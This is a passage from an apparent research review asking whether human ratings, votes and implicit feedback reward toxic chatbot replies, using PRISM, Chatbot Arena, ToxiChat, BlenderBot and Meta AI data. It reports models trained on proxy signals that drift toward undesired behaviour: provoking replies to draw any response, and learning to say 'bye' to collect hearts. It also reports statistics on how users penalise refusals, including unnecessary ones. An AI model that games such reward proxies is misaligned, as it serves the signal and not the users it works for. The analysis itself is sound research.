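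The researcher should run the comparison on ordinary scores as well as their logarithms, and should ignore very narrow wins. Kirk and colleagues suggest treating gaps of less than 5 to 10 points as ties, because people gave slightly different scores even to identical replies. With a threshold of 5 points, about a fifth of the comparisons they examined were ties. If toxic replies win mainly by one or two points, their advantage in first-place rankings may be weak evidence of what raters wanted.

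The data could also show whether the same people repeatedly favored toxic replies, although there is little evidence on any one person. Both explanations may be partly right, since a heated conversation could have low scores throughout and also contain a jibe that some participants loved and others hated.

### Scoring a reply and choosing between replies

Most preference datasets contain only choices between replies. These choices can't reliably stand in for scores, because people often judge replies differently when they score them separately than when they choose between them.

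Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had 13 crowdworkers score single replies from 1 to 7 and another 13 choose between the same replies in pairs. The scores and the choices disagreed on 59.4% of 500 pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format and a preference in the other, and the two formats favored opposite replies in only 14.2% of pairs. Replies tended to be closer in quality when the scores and choices disagreed, so small differences in what people paid attention to could decide the result. For one pair, the people choosing preferred a dense reply to a dull one, while the people scoring marked the dense reply down for being dense.

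Some of this disagreement may come from the raters rather than the format, because different people did the two tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this by having the same 33 students do both, using 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The students' scores and choices matched exactly 60% of the time and pointed in opposite directions 12% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things.

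Part of the mismatch is ordinary inconsistency, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices after three days, in the same format and without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply only 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had originally called it much better and falling to 59% when they had called it slightly better. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people's judgments of difficult pairs were inconsistent about a third of the time when the replies swapped places. If people agree with themselves 68% of the time within one format, 60% agreement across two formats suggests that the format itself has only a modest effect, although the studies used different tasks.

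None of these studies looked at toxicity separately, so they don't show whether people tolerate rudeness more when they choose between replies than when they score them. But they do affect how we should read PRISM's scores, because participants saw the replies side by side and may have scored each one relative to the others. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which people scored two replies shown together. For 58% of pairs, these scores implied a different preference from scores given separately. A toxic reply's score in PRISM may therefore depend partly on which replies appeared next to it.

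The format people use to judge replies can also change which training method looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using feedback from GPT-3.5, and used each model to pick the best of 64 replies from a small chatbot. When people judged the results by choosing, the model trained on choices improved the chatbot's win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively. Similarly, a developer who trained on first places in PRISM would slightly reward toxicity, while one who trained on scores would penalise it.

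### Users who were toxic first

Participants wrote their opening messages before they saw any replies, so the replies could not have provoked them. Kyrychenko and colleagues tested whether people who opened with a more toxic message judged toxic replies differently. They added an interaction term to the score regression, which lets the effect of a reply's toxicity depend on the toxicity of the opening message. Its coefficient is 0.244, with a printed interval of 0.078 to 0.419. Like the intervals for first place, this appears to be a 90% interval, and the 95% interval is about 0.04 to 0.45.

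The positive sign means that the penalty for a toxic reply shrinks as the user's own message becomes more toxic. Kyrychenko and colleagues write that users who prompt with toxicity tend to rate toxic replies higher. A reader could take this to mean that hostile users prefer toxic replies to civil ones, but it may mean only that they dislike toxic replies less than other users do. If both toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, and the coefficient for a perfectly civil user is close to −0.659, the effect of reply toxicity on the logarithm of the score is:

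−0.659 + 0.244 · (toxicity of the user's message)

A user whose message has a toxicity score of 0 would rate a maximally toxic reply 48% lower than a civil one. If the message scores 1, the maximum, the coefficient is −0.415 and the penalty falls to 34%, so even the most toxic users would mark toxic replies down. The penalty would disappear only at a message score of 2.7. If the errors in the two coefficients are independent, the 95% interval for the most toxic users' coefficient is about −0.73 to −0.10, which excludes a preference for toxicity.

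However, the published standard errors give some reason to doubt the 0-to-1 scale. The standard error of an interaction should be roughly that of the main effect divided by the standard deviation of the interacting variable. This rule works well for participants' characteristics. About half the participants were men, so the standard deviation for gender is 0.5 and the predicted standard error is 0.123 / 0.5, or 0.246. The published figure is 0.243. About 65% were white, which gives a prediction of 0.257, compared with a published 0.270.

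Kyrychenko and colleagues may have standardised user toxicity, which means measuring it in standard deviations from the average, or rescaled it in some other way. On a scale from 0 to 1, user toxicity could not have a standard deviation above 0.5, so its interaction term should have an error of at least about 0.25. The published error is 0.104, which would fit a standard deviation of about 1.2.

If they standardised it, the penalty for toxic replies would disappear when a user's message was 2.7 standard deviations more toxic than average, and beyond that point users would score toxic replies higher than civil ones. Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most 12% of messages can be that far above the average, and the real share is probably much smaller. The analysis code on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a site where researchers share their materials, should show which scale they used.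 On either scale, most users gave toxic replies lower scores, but only the 0-to-1 scale would rule out a preference for toxic replies among the most hostile users.

Perspective's sensitivity to particular words could also produce part of the interaction. One PRISM participant asked whether being fat is OK, and both the question and a direct answer may get higher toxicity scores because they contain the word "fat". An experiment could rule this out by varying how hostile a message is while keeping its subject fixed.

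### How the models answered toxic messages

Hostile users also received somewhat more toxic replies. In separate regressions, Kyrychenko and colleagues predicted each attribute of a reply from the attributes of the user's message. The message's toxicity was the strongest predictor of the reply's toxicity, with a coefficient of 0.197, so a message with a toxicity score of 1 would receive a reply scoring about 0.2 higher than a message with a score of 0. The ShareChat results showed the same pattern.

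The models returned only about a fifth of the toxicity they received. If a user then matched the tone of each reply, this simple calculation suggests the hostility would fade within a few messages. An opening message with a toxicity score of 0.8 would raise the reply's score by 0.16, and a user message that matched this increase would raise the next reply's score by only 0.03.

Toxic messages also received more compassionate replies (coefficient 0.288) and slightly more respectful ones, though compassionate messages had a much stronger effect on the compassion of replies (1.084). In replying to toxic messages, the models may have been responding to distress as well as hostility, since an angry message about losing a job can contain both.

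### Older and younger raters

Participants under 45 penalised toxicity more than older ones. The interaction between age group and toxicity is −0.864, more than three times its error of 0.268 in magnitude, so it is better supported than the interaction with user toxicity.

The difference between age groups is large, although the report of this analysis does not give a separate coefficient for each. If between half and three quarters of the participants were under 45, the overall coefficient of −0.659 implies a rough coefficient between −0.9 and −1.1 for younger participants and between −0.2 and 0 for older ones, so older participants may hardly have penalised toxicity at all.

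Age might not be the cause. Only the British and American samples roughly matched the census, so older participants may have come disproportionately from those two countries. Kyrychenko and colleagues controlled for gender, ethnicity and whether participants wanted AI to reflect their values, but not for country. White participants also seem to have penalised toxicity more (coefficient −0.625), but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Men did not clearly differ from other participants.

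### Feedback loops in personalised models

Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that models personalised to individual users might create feedback loops of negative content. A hostile user would reward toxic replies, and the model would learn to produce more of them, giving the user more to reward.

If user toxicity runs from 0 to 1, the scores do not support this prediction. Hostile users still give toxic replies lower scores, so a model trained to predict their scores would learn to avoid toxicity, though with a penalty about two thirds as large as for civil users. If the researchers standardised user toxicity, the loop could begin with the small group of users who do not penalise toxic replies or who score them higher.

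Training on users' top-ranked replies creates a more general risk, because toxicity slightly improved a reply's odds of being ranked first across all users. A model personalised this way could become more toxic even for someone who gives toxic replies low scores, if they dislike the alternatives more. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not report whether hostile users were especially likely to rank toxic replies first, which is the figure that matters most for this kind of training.

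No PRISM model learned from its users, so the data cover at most the first step of a feedback loop. To observe the full loop, researchers would have to retrain a model several times on the same person's feedback and measure whether both the person and the model became more hostile.

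## Chatbot Arena: votes between a toxic answer and a non-toxic one

In PRISM, refusals made it hard to tell whether raters chose a toxic reply because they liked it or because they disliked the polite reply next to it. The problem is worse on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site later renamed LMArena, because the non-toxic answer there is often a refusal.

### How people vote

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. Visitors can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. The site uses the votes to rate the models, much as chess organisations rate players. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that a draw also changes both models' ratings.

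Arena voters are anonymous volunteers who are not selected to match a population. They vote without scoring the answers, and they can ask for anything, including material a chatbot may refuse to write. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, point out that refusals can affect which models people use and whether they make risky requests.

### What happened when one answer was toxic

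*EvalTree* used OpenAI's moderation model to find pairs in which exactly one answer was toxic. The paper reports how often the toxic answer won and how often it won or tied, both for all such pairs and for those in one cluster of sensitive requests. The other figures in this table are calculated from these two rates.

| Outcome | All such pairs | Sensitive cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answer won | 50.89% | 86.84% |
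| Tie | 21.09% | 10.53% |
| Non-toxic answer won | 28.02% | 2.63% |
| Toxic answer's share of votes that named a winner | 64.5% | 97.1% |

Overall, the toxic answer won almost twice as often as it lost. In the sensitive cluster, it almost never lost.

The cluster comes from a method that sorts prompts into a tree of increasingly specific skills and ranks 64 models on each branch. On a branch about ethical and inclusive communication in sensitive contexts, two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The moderation model flagged 19.50% of the prompts on that branch, compared with 4.72% across the whole dataset. The researchers looked more closely at this branch because its ranking was odd, so its figures are probably more extreme than those for sensitive requests in general.

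The cluster may also contain as few as 38 pairs. The analysis gives only percentages, but they exactly fit 33 wins, 4 ties and 1 loss. The true total could be a larger multiple of 38, but no other total below 400 would produce both figures. With 38 pairs, the 95% interval for the toxic answer's win rate runs from about 73% to 94%, still well above the overall rate of 50.89%. The interval would be wider if a few people cast most of the votes.

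OpenAI's moderation model flags more than abuse, so many of the winning answers may not have been rude to anyone. When a user asks for an offensive joke and votes for the answer that provides one over a refusal, the vote may reflect a preference for chatbots that follow instructions.

### How voters treat refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured the penalty for refusing in 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with a single prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was right on 88% of the answers held back for testing. Pasch distinguishes ethical refusals, where the model declines on legal, moral or safety grounds, from technical refusals, where it lacks the necessary information or ability. A disclaimer raises either kind of concern but still attempts the task.

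| Type of answer | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 31% | 39% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 41% | 51% |

These rates include comparisons in which both models refused. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, while ethical disclaimers won 27%, so voters tolerated a warning much better when it came with help.

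The penalty for refusing is large enough to explain the overall *EvalTree* result even if voters had no preference for toxic answers. Ethical refusals lost 51% of all their comparisons, and presumably at least 51% of their comparisons with normal answers. With a win rate of 4%, they would get at most about 7% of the votes that named a winner, and normal answers would get at least 93%.

Now suppose that a third of the non-toxic answers were refusals, and that voters were indifferent to toxicity whenever both answers did the task. Counting only votes that named a winner, toxic answers would win:

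(1/3 × 93%) + (2/3 × 50%) ≈ 64%

This is almost exactly the observed 64.5%. If half the non-toxic answers were refusals, toxic answers would have won only about 36% of the other votes, so voters would have preferred the civil answer when both answers did the task. *EvalTree* describes the non-toxic answers as "often" refusals but doesn't give a share, so its overall figure is compatible with voters liking toxicity, disliking it or not caring. The 97% in the sensitive cluster is about what one would expect if nearly all the non-toxic answers there were refusals.

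Pasch also ran OpenAI's moderation model on the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals, and it flagged only 30% of them. The unflagged prompts included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Refusals did somewhat better on flagged prompts, which suggests that voters object most to refusals they consider unnecessary. If voters mainly wanted toxic material, refusals of flagged prompts should have done worse.

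The opposing answers may account for part of this difference. When a prompt is plainly harmful, the other model is more likely to refuse too, so each refusal is compared with a weaker answer. Pasch's comparison of flagged and unflagged prompts does not separate out the votes where both models refused. Taken at face value, the comparison shows that refusals of flagged prompts won about a fifth of the votes that named a winner, rather than 7%. At that rate, about half the non-toxic answers in the calculation above, rather than a third, would have to be refusals to produce the observed result.

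Refusals won most often when the request was hateful or illegal, at 15% to 17% of the time, compared with 5% for sexual and violent prompts. The published results for the sexual and violent categories are identical in every column, despite sample sizes of 42 and 234, so one of them may be a copying error.

### Whether voters resent being lectured

Voters might dislike a refusal because they didn't get what they wanted, or because they felt judged. In Pasch's regressions, which adjust for the models involved, answer length and similarity to the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can seem moralising or patronising, whereas users accept technical limits as a fact about the system.

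The gap may exist partly because technical refusals are sometimes the best answer available, rather than because they cause less resentment. If a user asks for today's gold price and one model admits that it has no current data, the other may invent a figure. A careful voter would prefer the refusal.

The wording of a refusal seems to matter. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher. Longer refusals may include reasons or alternatives, although Pasch did not measure these directly.

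A user study outside Arena supports the idea that people mind a flat refusal more than the missing details. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways a chatbot can respond to requests it might decline. Partial compliance, giving general information without actionable details, cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The chatbot's strategy explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. The study also found that chatbots rarely choose partial compliance on their own and that six reward models undervalued it.

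The penalty also depends on who is judging. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) is a second analysis of the same Arena comparisons, with two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, choosing between the answers. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 27% with Llama, compared with 8% among the human voters. After adjustments, the penalty for an ethical refusal was 12 points with GPT-4o as judge and 32 with people. For technical refusals, the penalty was almost the same with either judge, about 20 points.

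Pasch attributes the difference to safety training, which may teach models to rate ethical refusals highly. The difference may also arise because the human voters wrote the prompts and wanted answers, whereas the AI judge only compared the replies. The comparison can't separate these explanations because nobody other than the prompt writers judged the same pairs as the AI. Either way, a developer who replaced Arena voters with an AI judge would get quite different preference data from the same answers.

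### Sexual content and informal language

Movva and colleagues applied their sparse autoencoder to two larger sets of Arena votes, which cover models as recent as Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers. Refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any pattern they found in Arena. Cautious, noncommittal framing lowered it by 21 points.

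Where the refusal pattern was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other fulfilled it. One user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. The chosen answer wrote the interview, and the rejected one declined because the request implied harmful acts. The story is macabre but does not insult the user.

Answers that avoided sexual or intimate description had a win rate 14 points lower. Movva and colleagues tested whether refusals explained this, both by adjusting for the refusal pattern and by removing every pair in which a language model found an explicit refusal, about 8.8% of the data. The effect persisted both times, and they conclude that dislike of refusals is not the only reason toxic answers win.

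This is the best evidence in the Arena data that some voters want the content itself. It concerns sexual content, though, and an answer can fail to give users what they asked for without explicitly refusing, as when a user asks for an erotic story and gets a chaste romance. The autoencoder used only the difference between the two answers, so it could not separate users who had requested sexual material from those who had not.

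The descriptions of its patterns are also approximate. Another pattern, which the language model described as producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only 1 point. This is hard to reconcile with the other two results if the descriptions are taken literally. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as starting points for examining the data more closely.

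Their findings on tone are more relevant to rudeness. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal, expressive style, and flippant jokes raised an answer's win rate. PRISM raters disliked informality more than any other trait tested in the same comparison. The two groups may have had different preferences, or they may have asked about different topics, since a joke that works in reply to a request for a silly poem could be unwelcome in a conversation about abortion. Informal language also isn't necessarily hostile. These results make it plausible that a jibe would do better in Arena than in PRISM, but the comparison didn't measure this.

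### Agreement with the user's stance

An earlier study of Arena votes, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), suggests another reason a toxic answer might win. It used 5,240 pairs from one of the first public releases of Arena data, excluding ties and longer conversations. The pairs were chosen to cover a range of tasks and included 400 with unsafe prompts, identified using OpenAI's moderation model and toxicity tags already in the data.

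GPT-4-Turbo rated most of 29 properties of each answer, such as whether it was friendly, polite or harmless. For each pair, the researchers recorded which answer did better on each property and fitted a logistic regression to the votes. It works like the Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum as the difference in reward:

rA − rB = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉

Each φ is 1 if answer A did better on that property, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were equal. Each α measures how much voters cared about that property. If a property's α is 0.4, an answer that is better on that property and equal on all the others should win about 60% of the time.

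In the 388 pairs where the user had expressed a subjective stance, the property voters favored most was support for that stance. In GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of the same pairs, the most favored property was the absence of severe errors, and stance support was not among the top three. Li and colleagues do not report how often a supportive answer was also toxic, but the two could easily occur together. In the parking example, the user may have voted for the answer because it agreed with them rather than because of its jibe.

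On the 400 unsafe prompts, voters valued politeness, harmlessness and admitting limits least of the 29 properties. This may reflect a dislike of refusals rather than a taste for rude and harmful answers, because a typical refusal is polite, harmless and frank about what the chatbot won't do. None of the properties directly recorded whether an answer refused, so any dislike of refusals could only show up in the regression through properties like these.

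In conversations that involved small talk or value judgments, friendliness was among the three properties voters liked most, while politeness was among the three they liked least. The preference for friendliness also suggests that voters weren't looking for hostility. They may have found the "polite" answers stiff, or associated them with the standard phrases chatbots use to decline requests.

The rankings are uncertain because the researchers estimated 29 effects from only about 400 pairs in each of these groups. They also built their statistical model on the assumption that most effects were small, which pulls the estimates toward a 50% win rate. The order of the top few properties could easily change with another sample. Most of the answers came from models that developers have long since replaced, so the findings on stance are better treated as a hypothesis to test than as a description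 of today's voters.

### A toxic answer against a civil one that does the task

To separate raters' liking for toxicity from their dislike of refusals, researchers need votes between a toxic answer and a civil one that both do what the user asked. They could look for these in the existing Arena data by taking the pairs in which a classifier flagged exactly one answer, then discarding those in which either answer refused or quietly avoided part of the request. They should then analyse insults separately from sexual, violent and illicit material.

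They would also have to set aside prompts that ask for toxicity. If a user wants a friend mocked in a birthday speech, a gentle tribute fails at the task, however well written. The useful prompts are those an answer could fully address with or without an insult, such as how to contest a parking fine.

There may be too few suitable pairs. If toxicity raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, detecting this with the usual 80% probability takes about 780 votes that aren't ties. If 31% of votes are ties, as for normal answers in Pasch's data, that means about 1,130 pairs. Arena has collected far more votes than this, but most involve no toxic answer, and many of the rest would fail the other conditions.

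Researchers could create the right pairs in an experiment. For the question about the parking fine, they could write a civil, helpful answer, a rude answer with the same advice, a civil refusal and a rude refusal, then show voters two of the four at random. If voters care only about getting help, the two helpful answers should split the vote about evenly. If they like rudeness for its own sake, the rude version should beat the civil one both among the helpful answers and among the refusals. The researchers could also vary the target of the insult.

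## Reddit threads and BlenderBot: behaviour used in place of ratings

PRISM's participants and Arena's voters knew they were judging replies. People also do things in conversation that they don't mean as judgments, such as answering a message or dropping out. Developers can train models on records of this behaviour, which are cheap to collect and come from real use, but they have to guess what the behaviour reveals about people's preferences.

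### Agreement with offensive comments on Reddit

Reddit threads were a common source of training data for early chatbots. A model trained on them learns to write the reply a Reddit user would probably have written, whether or not anyone would choose it over another. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined agreement with offensive comments, one behaviour that models can learn this way.

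The researchers built ToxiChat, a set of 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. Half came from Reddit at large and half from ten forums with a high share of offensive comments. Within each half, they picked 500 threads at random and 500 whose last comment a classifier had flagged as offensive. They then added replies from DialoGPT, which was trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Both models have long been superseded.

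Five crowdworkers read each thread. They marked every comment as offensive or safe, and recorded whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral toward each earlier comment. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it. The workers often differed about stance, but their combined labels closely matched those of a careful annotator who checked 40 threads.

Human replies agreed with offensive comments 41.62% of the time and with safe ones 12.89% of the time. DialoGPT and GPT-3 showed a smaller gap, and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Baheti and colleagues ran their classifiers on 5 million threads and found that Reddit users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones. The exact ratio is uncertain because the stance classifier could not confidently label about 27% of replies to offensive comments,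 compared with 9% of replies to safe ones.

DialoGPT's developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases from its training data. This reduced swearing more than offence. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66.47% of those by Reddit users. A word filter will miss a reply that endorses an insult without using a rude word of its own.

### Who replies and who stays silent

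Baheti and colleagues suggest that Reddit users hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they agree with it. Those who disagree move on, and the remaining replies form an echo chamber. The figure of 41.62% may therefore not mean that Reddit users approve of offensive comments more than of safe ones.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a similar problem in training on clicks and copied text. In their notation, the feedback that a developer observes is:

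Y = Y* · T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 if the user acts on that opinion. When Y is 0, the user may have disliked the reply, or may have liked it and done nothing. People also act more readily on some replies than on others. For example, they may copy a good factual answer, but they rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. On Reddit, by contrast, the data can also show disagreement, but only if the reader writes it down.

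A simple calculation shows how much reply rates would have to differ to explain the ToxiChat result. Suppose that 12.89% of readers agree with a comment, whether it is safe or offensive, and that all readers are equally likely to reply to a safe one. For 41.62% of the replies to offensive comments to agree, readers who agree would have to be about 4.8 times as likely to reply as other readers. If a quarter of readers agreed with the offensive comments, a ratio of about 2.1 would be enough. ToxiChat doesn't include readers who didn't reply, so the data can't show which case is closer to the truth.

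*The Chilling* (2025), a study of attacks on journalists, offers some indirect support for the silence explanation. Supporters appeared only in the early stages of conversations, while attackers and bystanders became more toxic over time. The study concludes that the hostility probably discouraged supporters from taking part. But they may also have stayed out of the later arguments because they only wanted to encourage the journalist.

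The choice of forums probably also matters. ToxiChat's ten offensive forums included r/MGTOW, r/AskThe_Donald and r/atheism, where many readers share an outlook, so an insult aimed at outsiders would draw agreement even if every reader replied. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that toxic comments drew slightly more engagement in forums that Reddit later banned than elsewhere on the site. The type of comment could also contribute to the gap, because an insult usually contains an opinion that the next person can agree with, while many safe comments ask a question or tell a story.

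### Agreement and preference

Even if Reddit users did agree more with offensive comments, this would not show that they prefer toxic replies, because ToxiChat records people's stance toward the message they were answering, not a choice between two replies. In the parking example, a reply could politely agree that the charges are too high, or defend them while calling the user an idiot. Someone who joins in an attack on the council might still prefer the polite reply.

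The crowdworkers' labels do not separate offensive language well from agreement with an offensive comment. They marked 90.7% of the Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment as offensive, possibly in part because they considered the agreement itself offensive. The closest parallel in preference data is Li and colleagues' finding that Arena voters favored answers that supported their own stance. If raters reward agreement, a model will learn to side with hostile users, and some of its replies will be toxic because of what they endorse.

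An early version of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook (now Meta), showed that a chatbot can be polite and still agree with offensive comments. Its developers trained it first on Reddit and then on about 5,000 polite conversations. Baheti and colleagues gave it 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, and human evaluators marked only 13.6% of its replies as offensive, compared with 26.0% for DialoGPT. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment 26.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% for DialoGPT. It often began these replies with a friendly phrase such as "I know right?"

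To reduce both problems, Baheti and colleagues used their classifiers to find Reddit threads whose final reply was inoffensive and neutral toward the comment before it, and trained DialoGPT further on them. On the same 250 threads, agreement fell from 21.2% to 17.2% and offensive replies fell from 26.0% to 18.4%. The paper reports these as relative reductions of 19% and 29%.

The fall in agreement, 10 replies out of 250, is only slightly more than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The fall of 19 in offensive replies is about twice its standard error. A larger automatic test suggests that the neutral examples were important. When DialoGPT was trained on inoffensive replies alone, it gave far fewer offensive replies, but its rate of agreement with offensive comments rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When the training replies were both inoffensive and neutral, the rate was 9.0%.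 The researchers left out disagreeing replies because they could confidently identify only about 10,000 of them, so the model learned to sidestep offensive comments rather than object to them.

### The user's next message as a score

Unlike ToxiChat, which covers people's replies to each other, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) examines people's replies to a chatbot. Meta had released conversations from August 2022 to January 2023 between the public and a later version of BlenderBot, with 3.1 million messages from each side. The researchers wanted to know whether a user's next message could stand in for a rating of the chatbot's last one.

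The researchers tried several signals, including whether the user replied at all, whether the reply had at least 5 or 20 words, and whether its tone was positive or joyful. For each signal, they trained a classifier to read a conversation up to the chatbot's latest message and predict whether the signal would follow. The classifiers were right 60% to 76% of the time on test data where guessing would be right half the time. Signals based on the whole remaining conversation, such as the number of later messages, were too hard to predict, so the researchers dropped them.

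The chatbot received no further training. For each conversation, it produced 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one most likely to draw the desired reaction. Crowdworkers then compared this reply with one from the ordinary BlenderBot, and the majority of five votes decided each comparison. There were 200 comparisons for the more promising signals and 100 for the other two. GPT-3.5 separately labelled whether each reply contained anything controversial and whether it was unfriendly or confrontational toward the user. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

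| Signal used to pick replies | Lead over ordinary BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User's reply has 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User's reply has 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive or neutral reply, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Positive reply, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
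| Joyful reply, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting replies likely to get any response produced the most controversial messages and did not improve quality. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may have provoked users into writing back. An angry correction counts as a response, and a tirade easily passes a 20-word threshold. Selecting for positive or joyful reactions excludes most such responses, and it made both controversial and unfriendly messages rarer.

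The harmful effects are less certain than the beneficial ones. Each percentage comes from 200 replies, so the rise in controversial messages from 17.0% to 24.5% is a little under two standard errors. The rise in unfriendly messages from 9.0% to 12.5% is a difference of only seven replies and could well be chance. The fall in controversial messages to 8.5% with the joy signal is about two and a half standard errors. The clearest result is the 16-percentage-point difference in controversial messages between the joy signal and the signal for any reply.

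The 20-word signal had the largest lead in the human comparisons, although its replies were slightly more often unfriendly. When Pang and colleagues removed the replies that GPT-3.5 had marked as off-topic, insincere, controversial or unfriendly, the lead grew from 12 to about 16 points. The removed replies had therefore been doing worse than the rest, so the lead is not evidence that the crowdworkers liked unfriendliness. The instructions also described a good reply as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", so crowdworkers who followed them would mark down a sneering reply that some users might have enjoyed. PRISM gave its participants no such guidance.

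A message can also be controversial without being toxic. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may be unable to discuss social injustice or an unfortunate event in the user's life. The figures on unfriendliness are more relevant to a developer who wants fewer insults, and they varied less between signals.

### Later systems that learn from users

Meta has since trained a chatbot directly on a sign of approval, the heart that users can give a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would receive a heart. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on live traffic. When hearts had the most weight, users gave 28% more of them, a rise from about 0.10% to 0.13% of messages.

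The replies became more cheerful, which fits the BlenderBot results for joy. But the share of replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation and the model learned to say goodbye. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since users seldom react warmly to them. A signal of approval can therefore discourage rudeness and still reflect the dislike of refusals that is prominent in Arena.

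Training on users' written reactions has had mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in the later messages of real chatbot conversations. Training on what users had asked for, as well as whether they were satisfied, helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports clearer gains from combining users' follow-up messages with their long-term conversation history.

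### Staying in a toxic conversation

Using continued conversation as a sign of quality assumes that people leave when they are unhappy, and Perspective's definition of toxicity rests on a similar assumption. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on about 500 million comments from eight platforms, from Usenet in 1989 to Twitter and YouTube in the 2020s, in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*.

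Avalle and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its Perspective score exceeded 0.6. They measured participation in each stretch of a long thread by dividing the number of different people commenting by the number of comments, so ten people writing 20 comments would give 0.5. Participation usually fell as threads went on, while the share of toxic comments stayed about level. Threads with unusually many toxic comments lost participants in much the same way as the others. They conclude that toxicity does not always drive people away.

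This makes a reply weaker evidence of satisfaction. If people keep talking in toxic threads about as much as in civil ones, a chatbot that keeps a user talking may be pleasing or annoying them. The BlenderBot results are consistent with both happening. The most toxic parts of conversations also tended to coincide with bursts of activity, so a model rewarded for lively exchanges could learn from many hostile ones.

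The participation measure would not change, though, if one person left after an insult and another took their place, so it shows that toxic threads keep going rather than that individuals put up with them. Avalle and colleagues also note that their data does not cover people who read without commenting. Toxicity might keep such people from joining at all, as Baheti and colleagues proposed for Reddit, so the two studies are compatible.

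Avalle and colleagues also checked whether toxic comments received more likes or upvotes on the five platforms where they could compare them. Above a toxicity score of 0.6, likes never rose with toxicity. Liking a comment takes much less effort than writing a reply and exposes the person less, so if offensive comments had wider approval, one might expect them to get more likes. The lack of a rise is some evidence that the high agreement on Reddit depends on who chooses to reply, but it isn't conclusive, partly because likes also depend on how many people see a comment.

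### Grok's replies in political disputes

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a thread. Other people can like or reply to its answers, as they would with a person's post. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 such threads, dating from March to early October 2025.

Users often asked Grok to settle arguments about elections, wars, vaccines and race. One asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok narrowly favoured Peter Obi, citing a cleaner record. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that 38% of a random sample of 169,137 requests to Grok from spring 2025 concerned politics. Most users wanted information or a fact check, and only 12.5% of requests were attempts to debate.

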